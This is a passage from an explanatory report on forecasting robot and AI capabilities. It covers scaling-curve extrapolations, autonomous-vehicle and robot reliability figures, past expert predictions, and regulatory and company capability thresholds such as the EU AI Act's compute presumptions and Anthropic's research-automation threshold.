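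In a second case, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency had identified many reports of the cars passing stopped school buses. Most of those incidents happened after Waymo had finished a software fix, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry isn't a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

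The construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so crash rates don't include them. A company can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still have a fault serious enough for a regulator to stop part of its service.

Waiting for crashes is also a slow way to measure the worst risks. To show with 95% confidence that a type of event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one. At four million miles a week, that takes almost a year and a half, during which the software will have changed many times. Testers can instead create difficult situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, this way in simulation and on a test track. The system demonstrated only 6 of the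 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known to look for.

### Hours between failures for robots that handle objects

Public evidence of this kind is much harder to find for robots in warehouses, factories and homes. Generalist's 99% success rates and Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes come from the companies' own tests, not from logs of paid work. To show how reliable its robots are, an operator would have to publish how long they worked, how often a person stepped in and how much work the robots got done.

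A success rate from a demonstration isn't enough to calculate those figures, which also depend on how often the robot makes an attempt and how long each failure takes to fix. The table assumes that the robot attempts one item a minute and that a person needs five minutes to deal with each failure.

| Success rate per item | Working time between failures | Failures in eight working hours | Uptime |
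|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 0.05 | 99.95% |

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time looks almost perfect in a ten-minute video, but it still fails about five times a shift. The effect on uptime depends on how long each recovery takes. Uptime barely drops if the robot can recover by itself in ten seconds, but it falls to about 63% if each failure takes an engineer an hour to fix.

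It takes about 3,000 consecutive successes, or 50 hours at this pace, to show that a robot belongs in the third row. Generalist's longest reported run is just over 200 vacuum cleaners. Long runs also expose a robot to causes of failure that a short test leaves out, such as worn fingers or a supplier's new packaging.

Crash rates don't show how often cars rely on remote help. A car that gets advice from a remote worker and then continues safely adds nothing to the crash rate, and a warehouse robot could look fully autonomous in the same way. California collects some of the missing information for cars with safety drivers. Its annual report gives the miles driven, over 9 million in the latest year, and the occasions when the driver took over, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

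Hours of operation can also overstate how much useful work a machine does. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 but drove almost half of its miles there without a passenger. Similarly, a warehouse robot's hours of operation could include time spent waiting for boxes.

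## From a fitted curve to a forecast

To turn a scaling curve into a date, a forecaster has to choose a task and a success rate that would matter, then extend the curve to see how much data that success rate needs. The forecaster also has to estimate how fast the supply of data is growing. If it doubles every T years, then:

years to wait = T × log₂(data needed ÷ data available now)

Each step adds uncertainty, which is easy to forget because the formula always gives a single number.

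### A worked example

Xiaomi's experiment suits this exercise because it relates hours of pretraining data to how often real robots completed whole tasks. Across four household tasks, the failure rate was 47% with about 2,500 hours, about 31% with 10,000 and 25% with 20,000. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also gives a score for about 5,000 hours, but only in a chart, so the fits below exclude it.

The table gives extrapolations from four curves fitted to those three points. The logistic curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of data, and it levels off at 0% and 100%. It is equivalent to a power law for the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) instead of the failure rate.

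| Curve | Success at 100,000 hours | Hours for 90% success | Hours for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 85% | 410,000 | about 800 million |
| Logistic | 87% | 200,000 | 31 million |
| Power law, floor of 5% | 84% | 1 million | no number is enough |
| Power law, floor of 15% | 81% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

All four curves pass within one percentage point of every score, so the results can't show which is right. The curves still roughly agree at 100,000 hours. To reach 99% success, the power law without a floor requires about 26 times as much data as the logistic curve, and the two curves with floors never reach that level.

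The data forecast depends even more on the target success rate than on whether the curve is a power law or logistic. Reaching 99% success takes about 2,000 times as much data as reaching 90% under the power law, and about 160 times as much under the logistic curve.

Chance variation in the trials makes all these figures much less certain. If each score comes from 100 trials, the 95% interval for the hours needed to reach 90% success under the plain power law runs from about 80,000 to about 200 million. The estimate of 1,191 place-object pairs for the mouse task had a similar problem.

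The example also changes only the amount of gripper data used in pretraining. Every model then had the same further training, drawn from a collection of about 10,000 hours that includes over 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's own robot recordings. A company that collected a thousand times as much gripper data would be unlikely to leave its robot data unchanged. The average also covers only four tasks. If the robot's success rate never rose above 95% on one of them, its average would stay below 99% even if it never failed at the other three.

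So this is an illustration of the method, not a forecast for household robots.

### How fast the data supply grows

In August 2025, the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about a year of recordings. By November 2026, NVIDIA held a million hours (about 114 years) of people's head and hand movements with matching video, and had released a tenth of them, according to O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NVIDIA recorded people and Goldberg was counting robot data, but the supply of data has clearly grown very fast.

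Growth rates are harder to estimate. In February 2026, Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA said their 20,854-hour dataset was more than 20 times larger than earlier efforts. *DreamDojo* used 44,000 hours, at the time the largest video dataset for pretraining a world model. Going from 20,854 hours to a million in nine months would mean doubling every seven weeks, but NVIDIA may have had more data in February than Zheng's group used.

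Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over half a million in April 2026. If that growth is exponential, the dataset doubles about every five and a half months and reaches 31 million hours in less than three years. An unsigned company profile, *Generalist AI*, puts the collection rate at over 10,000 hours a week. A constant 10,000 hours a week would also bring the total to about half a million by April, but at that rate it would take almost 60 years to reach 31 million.

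Potter cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The growth of robot data depends on budgets.

Those budgets are rising fast. Maxinsights, which sells recordings of people doing everyday work, went from $1 million to $250 million in annualised revenue in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. A promotional article, 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！* (2026), says the company has delivered about 2 million hours of recordings. Dyna Robotics pretrained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video and describes a path to 10 million.

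Cost gives a rough check on the larger numbers. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports an unnamed expert's estimate that footage costs about 100 yuan an hour to capture and another 500 to 700 to prepare for training, or about $100 an hour in total. At that price, 410,000 hours would cost about $40 million, 31 million hours about $3 billion and 800 million hours about $80 billion. A well-funded start-up could afford the first and a large technology company the second. The third would require either a much lower price or a very strong justification.

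Hours are also a poor unit for a supply forecast. The roboticist Peng Pai (彭湃) said at a panel, recorded in 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), that 100 kilometres on an empty road at midday might teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction could expose a real weakness. Peng also said that the industry's million-hour targets were often converted from the amount of text that language models use, and that nobody can yet verify or refute those targets.

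The fastest-growing supply of data is video of people, but Xiaomi's curve describes recordings from hand-held grippers. Figure reports about 50,000 hours of uploads a day, enough to pass 410,000 hours in just over a week. Nobody knows how many hours of this video would equal one hour of Xiaomi's recordings.

### From hours to years

The next table starts from the 100,000 hours of gripper data that Xiaomi already has. It shows the wait if the supply doubles every year, with the wait for doubling every six months in brackets.

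| Curve | Years to 90% success | Years to 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 2.0 (1.0) | 13 (6.5) |
| Logistic | 1.0 (0.5) | 8.3 (4.1) |
| Power law, floor of 5% | 3.3 (1.7) | never |
| Power law, floor of 15% | never | never |

Estimates in years differ much less than estimates in hours because the formula takes a logarithm. A 26-fold disagreement about data becomes a disagreement of under five years if the supply doubles annually, and about two and a half years if it doubles every six months. Forecasters who expect fast growth can therefore be fairly wrong about the exponent without changing the forecast much, as long as there is no floor.

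Sampling error still leaves a wide range. With 100 trials per score and annual doubling, the power law without a floor puts 90% success anywhere from already achieved to 11 years away.

Steady doubling over long periods is also a strong assumption. A company that doubled its data every six months until it had 800 million hours would collect about 600 million of them in the final year, at a cost of around $60 billion. A forecaster who extends the growth rate that far is also predicting an enormous industry.

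### Extrapolations with known outcomes

Dyna's results provide a better test than any goodness-of-fit figure because they cover a thousandfold range of data. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company trained one model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video. After further training on robot data, the model scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% in aggregate on 14 tasks.

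From the first three scores alone, a power law fitted to the gap below 100% predicts 53% at a million hours, a straight line against the logarithm of the data predicts 56%, and a logistic curve predicts 58%. The power law was within a point of the actual score over a tenfold extrapolation, and the logistic curve, the least accurate of the three, was about five points too high.

On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot scored 0% at every dataset size up to 100,000 hours, then 90% at a million. No curve fitted to three scores of zero could have predicted that jump. If this task was one of the 14 and all had equal weight, it accounts for more than six of the eight points that the aggregate gained in the last step, and the other tasks improved by less than two points on average. The aggregate forecast would then have been right mainly because of an unpredictable jump on one task.

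For the 10 million hours Dyna plans, a power law fitted to all four scores predicts 61%, and a logistic curve predicts 67%. The same power law reaches 90% at about 200 trillion hours, whereas the one fitted to Xiaomi's results reaches it at 410,000. The two companies used different tasks, recordings and scoring, so neither curve can be used to predict the other company's results.

Generalist's results show that a forecast based only on data can be far too pessimistic. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* gives average success rates of 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. With Xiaomi's exponent of 0.30, cutting failures from 36% to 1% would take about 140,000 times as much data, or more than eight years if the data doubled every six months. Generalist made that improvement in five months with roughly twice the data.

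Data alone could explain that improvement only if the data-scaling exponent were above 5, and no robot study has found an exponent close to that. The company had also changed its methods. Generalist says GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the task data and training steps. The comparison is favorable to the company because it uses three tasks that went well, but The Robot Report notes that Generalist itself had not considered GEN-0 good enough for commercial use.

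Errors also occur in the other direction. The driving curves of Naumann and colleagues underestimated data requirements by about 40% at two to four times the fitted range. No consistent bias has appeared that a forecaster could correct for.

### What shifts the curve

A larger or better-trained vision-language model can partly replace robot data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same action-generating network to vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They froze each vision-language model and kept the robot demonstrations and training budget the same.

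On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, a policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 87.8% of attempts after ten demonstrations per task. A policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 85.6% after 50. If the number of demonstrations doubles every year, a policy that needs one-fifth as many will reach a given success rate about 2.3 years sooner.

The backbone may also change how quickly performance improves with data. In simulated kitchens, the smaller backbones succeeded in 22% to 26% of attempts with 30 demonstrations per task and 43% to 46% with 100. The largest improved from 30.7% to 54.9%. These results give exponents of about 0.26 for the smaller backbones and 0.36 for the largest, so halving failures would take about 14 times as much data with the smaller backbones but only 7 times as much with the largest. Hestness and colleagues had found that better model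 designs reduced error without changing the exponent. Two dataset sizes are too few to show that robotics differs in this way, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that the exponent stays fixed.

However, performance did not improve steadily with backbone size. When the researchers disturbed the scenes and objects, one 32-billion-parameter backbone scored 22.8%, lower than both 2-billion-parameter ones, while the largest scored 45.1%. On a simulated assembly task with everything randomised, no backbone scored above 1.3%. With a real robot, success at inserting a charger rose from 4 in 10 to 9 in 10, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The largest backbone also came from a different developer and had a different design, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

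Practice in simulation could shift the curve further. Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, whose developers now spend most of their training computation on reinforcement learning. He argues that imitation and human corrections won't make robots reliable enough, because people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He favours rebuilding real scenes in a conventional simulator and letting the robot practise there before returning it to the real world. The table-leg experiment, in which practice raised success to 98% with only 50 demonstrations, is a small example of this approach. If it works widely, hours of recordings will be the wrong quantity to forecast, because computation and simulator quality will matter more.

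The effects of better hands and sensors are harder to forecast. A wrist camera let Xu and colleagues' robot reach higher precision without extra demonstrations. Touch could help in the same way, but the panel reported by 虎嗅网 blamed the lack of touch data on a shortage of suitable sensors, and the dataset it mentioned has only 3,000 hours. A new sensor can improve what a robot learns from each hour of data while making older recordings less useful, since they contain no readings from it. A developer who adds touch may therefore get a better scaling curve but have much less data to train on.

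Better data can have as large an effect as better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined language-model recipes and training texts from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results at a fixed amount of computation. Better text raised computing efficiency 12-fold, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The experiments were small, and they measured gains in computation rather than in hours of demonstrations. The formula for waiting time doesn't include improvements in data quality, but if robot data improved at a similar rate, the value of each hour would double about every 20 months.

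### A trend that bent upward

Progress may not continue at its past rate, as a recent example from language modelling shows. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the same measure as pretraining loss) of its base models on text from its own codebase that the models had not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

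At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate. Someone who extended the old line in February 2026 would have expected loss to reach its current level in about 2031.

These lines describe loss over time, so the break doesn't mean that the relationship between loss and data has changed. Under a power law, if data doubles at a steady rate, loss falls by less each year. The decline can therefore speed up only if inputs grow faster or each unit of input becomes more useful, and a forecast needs assumptions about both.

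The steep section of the chart could have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep section is partly a delayed return to an older trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of test text was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into units.

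Loss also did not reflect a lot of earlier progress. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while reasoning and later stages of training made the models far more capable. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

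Broader measures of ability show breaks at other times. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, while a single straight line was the best fit for the fourth. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use a long output to work through a problem.

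If robots sped up sevenfold, the 13-year wait for 99% success in the worked example would shrink to less than two years, though none of this implies that they will. A forecast that treats past rates as a limit can be wrong by more than a decade even if the fitted curve is correct.

### Forecasts based on judgement

People were forecasting what robots could do long before there were scaling curves to extend, and some of the dates they gave have now passed. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones, and 352 replied. Their median forecast was that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by the early 2020s. They expected a machine to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026.

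Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed it every year. His sceptical forecasts are useful to test because he usually gave the earliest year he thought something could happen. Among the optimists, Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
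|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey: folding laundry like a shop employee | Early 2020s (median) | Missed |
| Grace's survey: a good high-school essay | About 2026 (median) | Chatbots managed it about three years early |
| Brooks: restricted driverless taxi services in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Held |
| Brooks: driverless taxis with free choice of stops in part of one major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had arguably done it by 2024 |
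| Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed, with a small Tesla service starting in 2025 |

The researchers' predicted dates were too early for cloth and too late for text, so shifting every date in the same direction would not have corrected the forecasts. Laundry was probably harder to judge because a video of a robot folding one shirt looks close to success. In 2024, Physical Intelligence showed a general-purpose robot model folding a basket of clothes, but more slowly than a person.

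Brooks's record is mixed as well. His 2032 date looks about eight years too late, though a strict reader could object that Waymo's cars sometimes get remote help and can't stop at every kerb. Some of his other forecasts are still open, including his prediction that dexterous robot hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

The two kinds of date are not equally easy to get wrong, because "no earlier than 2032" fails only if the event comes early and "by 2020" fails only if it comes late. A sceptic can build a good record by giving distant dates, and an optimist can avoid failure by giving no dates. If a date is a median forecast, the event should come after it half the time, so the missed laundry date alone proves little.

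A fairer test is to ask everyone for the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated year. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave laundry folding a 50% chance by the median date gets a penalty of 0.25. Someone who was 99% sure of a million robotaxis in 2020 gets 0.98, and so does someone who was 99% sure that a service like Waymo's would not exist by 2024. Forecasts from fitted curves can be scored the same way once they include a range.

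The wording of a question can matter as much as the expertise of the people answering it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues found a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Because the two questions are so similar, the 69-year gap is better evidence of how people answer surveys than of what robots will be able to do.

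Forecasting platforms require people to commit to precise conditions and let them update their answers, but the questions don't always separate physical tasks from other tasks. In a long-running Metaculus question, people forecast when a general AI system will arrive. The system must assemble a complicated model car from its instructions and pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. The forecast date moved much closer in the early 2020s as language models improved. The question can resolve only when a system meets every condition, so the date is at best an upper limit for the robot task and doesn't show which condition forecasters expect to take longest.

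Vedder's essay, by contrast, is specific about the method but gives no date or success rate. He has "a high degree of confidence" that practice in conventional simulators will win. To make this claim testable, he could give the probability that a robot trained this way will complete 90% of trials on chores like Figure's, in unfamiliar homes, by the end of 2028. Sceptics could give their own probability for the same event.

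## What legal and company triggers measure today

As of December 2026, hardly any legal rule depends on what robots can do, so a forecast of their abilities can bring few legal duties into force. Legislators have mostly tied duties to facts that are easier to establish, such as the computation used to train a model, the purpose of a machine or the roads a car may use. Some AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies, but for abilities other than handling objects.

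### Training compute

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to test directly, so the law uses training compute as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of training. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds and report serious incidents.

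A developer can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can also decide on its own to put a model in the class. The set of models covered may change as the technology advances and as society adapts to it, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

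A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model above it that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose, as Tech Jacks Solutions explains, and its developer has to meet rules on documentation and copyright.

American thresholds are higher. The table sets them beside the European ones.

| Rule | Operations in training | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
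|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 (a guideline) | Can generate text, speech, images or video | In force |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | Must be a general-purpose model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |
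| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

The 2023 order set a lower threshold for models trained on genetic sequences, because its drafters thought even a fairly small one could be dangerous. None of these rules has a separate threshold for robot data.

SB 53 covers some physical harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The definition requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A robot could in principle meet this definition, but the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a dangerous robot running a smaller model.

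### Where robot models fall

Developers rarely publish the computation behind a robot model, but it is possible to estimate. A standard approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per example × examples

A model divides images, instructions and movements into pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

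For EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 8,192 examples in each, or about 820 million examples. They updated every parameter. The other two numbers are assumptions. Their design resembles NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which has about 2 billion parameters, so 3 billion is a reasonable guess for a newer model, and 500 tokens is plausible for one camera image, a short instruction and a chunk of movements. The total is then:

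6 × (3 × 10^9) × 500 × (8.2 × 10^8) ≈ 7 × 10^21 operations

That estimate is a little under a thousandth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. It would be about 3 × 10^21 with 2 billion parameters and 300 tokens, and about 3 × 10^22 with 7 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens. The later training stages used far fewer examples and add at most 13%.

The hardware gives a rough check that doesn't depend on the guesses about the model. Zheng and colleagues used 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors. If each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, together they would need six months at full theoretical speed to reach 10^25 operations, and real training runs operate well below that speed.

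So the best-documented scaling study with human video is far below the threshold, though robot companies could reach it by carrying out plans they have already announced. The next table keeps the 500 tokens per example and EgoScale's sampling rate of about 11 examples per second of video, and changes only the model size and the hours of video. The last three rows are hypothetical models.

| Parameters | Hours of video | Operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
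|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (EgoScale, assumed) | 20,854 | 7 × 10^21 | 0.07% |
| 5 billion | 100,000 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 118% |

A model trained on the 10 million hours that Dyna Robotics is aiming for could cross the EU threshold on robot training alone, unless the company sampled the video more sparsely or used a smaller model.

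Even then, a robot model might not count as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. The Commission's guidelines list models that can generate language, or images and video from text, but not models that generate joint movements. Lawyers could still dispute the status of a model like Figure's, which isn't built on a language model, because the Act's own definition is broader and depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

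Compute is also a poor measure of the robot data used to train a model. GigaAI's models all used about the same amount of compute, but those trained on more human video did better on real robots, so a compute threshold can't distinguish the better models from the worse ones.

### How the backbone changes the count

The AI Act counts cumulative computation, including the training of any vision-language model that a robot model starts from. That earlier training can easily account for most of the total. Training a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is 16 times the estimate for EgoScale's robot training and already above the EU's lower threshold.

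The largest backbone in the ScaleVLA experiments has 552 billion parameters. If it had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, using every parameter for each token, its training would have taken about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, three times the systemic-risk threshold. Many models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this backbone used a tenth, the figure would be 3.3 × 10^24, well under the threshold. Of two robots with the same arm and demonstrations, one could therefore exceed the threshold and the other not, because their backbones use different fractions of their parameters for each token.

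A robot company that adapts someone else's backbone doesn't necessarily take on a provider's legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original computation. EgoScale's robot training would be about 6% of the computation for the 2-billion-parameter backbone, so the duties would normally stay with whoever trained the backbone, who may know nothing about the robot.

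Technology's Legal Edge reports that developers who shrink a model must still count the computation used to create the original, whether they distil it into a smaller model (train the smaller one to copy it) or store its numbers less precisely. Both are common ways to fit a model onto a robot's own computer.

A system like Auriga, which needs no robot training, adds nothing to the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Connecting the model to a robot arm therefore doesn't change OpenAI's duties under the AI Act.

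### Intended use and product type

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for, not on compute. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes hiring and education, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness.

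These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it published on July 24, 2026 and which took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026) and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

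The Omnibus also moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. For most robots, this matters more than the delay, because the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to products in Section B, where cars and aircraft already were. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the stated reason for the move, which is to simplify the rules by regulating AI in machines through machinery law.

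The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, object to the wait in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards voluntarily in the meantime, but they point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. They also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes.

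The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes close. A learned model used only to fold towels doesn't trigger this requirement if the robot has a conventional safety stop, however well the model folds. A much less capable robot would still need the outside assessment if its safety stop were learned.

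Manufacturers still have to assess the risks of the whole machine. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards for this, even before the harmonised European standards appear, because they could otherwise be liable.

### Operating conditions

Road regulators have more experience licensing machines that act on their own. Their best-known scale is the driving-automation levels from the engineering body SAE International, which run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver under stated conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere a person could drive.

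The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for the driving and under what conditions, though people often read them as grades of ability. A shuttle that drives slowly around one car park can be Level 4, while a car that handles almost any motorway with its owner watching the road is Level 2. Ranking the two by what they can do would probably put the car first.

Permits for self-driving cars work in a similar way. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and each covers particular places and conditions. Another state agency decides whether the operator may carry paying passengers. The DMV can also withdraw part of a permit because of how the cars behave, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Operators submit evidence of the cars' ability in their applications and later reports, but no published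 success rate or data total automatically qualifies them for a permit.

Britain has come closest to writing ability into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a capability threshold based on human performance. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding how to measure a careful driver, which is left to officials.

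### Robot standards

Standards for robots mostly limit what happens when a robot touches someone or fails. ISO, the international standards body, revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. For arms that share a workspace with people, the standard draws on limits for force and pressure on each part of a person's body, which an arm can meet even if it can't do its job. In a sustained squeeze, the force limits include about 65 newtons against the face and 140 against the hand.

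Humanoids pose a safety problem that these standards weren't written to address. Cutting the power is the usual response to danger, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It covers stability and safe stopping, but not how many tasks a robot can do.

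An older standard, ISO 9283, does measure performance. Testers send an industrial arm to the same point many times and record how far it lands from the target and how much its positions vary. The test is repeatable, and its results are easy to compare between arms. But it measures the mechanism under fixed commands, which is a small part of what a learned policy needs to complete a task. In the peg experiments, changing the demonstrations changed the achievable tolerance by more than a millimetre with the same simulated arm.

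The closest thing to a general scale of robot ability is a Chinese standard issued in 2025 by an industry group led by Beijing's humanoid robot innovation centre. It grades humanoids from L1 to L5 on perception, decision-making, execution and cooperation with people. Group standards are voluntary in China, and reaching L3 or L4 creates no legal duty. Like an average score on a robot benchmark, a single grade combines several abilities that can improve at different rates.

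### Company capability thresholds

Several AI developers have published policies with capability thresholds, which on paper call for stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. In the 2025 versions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the main categories were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind had also added harmful manipulation. Neither policy had a threshold for what a robot can physically do, although Google DeepMind builds robot models.

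Robotics appears in one threshold of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework from the company that makes the Claude models. The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A model might cross this threshold by designing better robots much faster than people can, but not merely by operating a robot well.

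For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this heading. Its reasons are that AI research probably suits current models best, is easier to assess than the other fields and could speed up all the other threats. So even the robotics research threshold currently has no test.

### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic considers the AI-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers it met if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation.

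Anthropic's policy defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and with the fastest pace it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computers, must plausibly explain much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

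The important words for forecasting are that Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. An expectation is enough.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic used that option, stating in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the decision rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was only about that model.

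Allowing a forecast makes sense here because a speed-up shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. According to Zinner, the company's first filing, on October 26, warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

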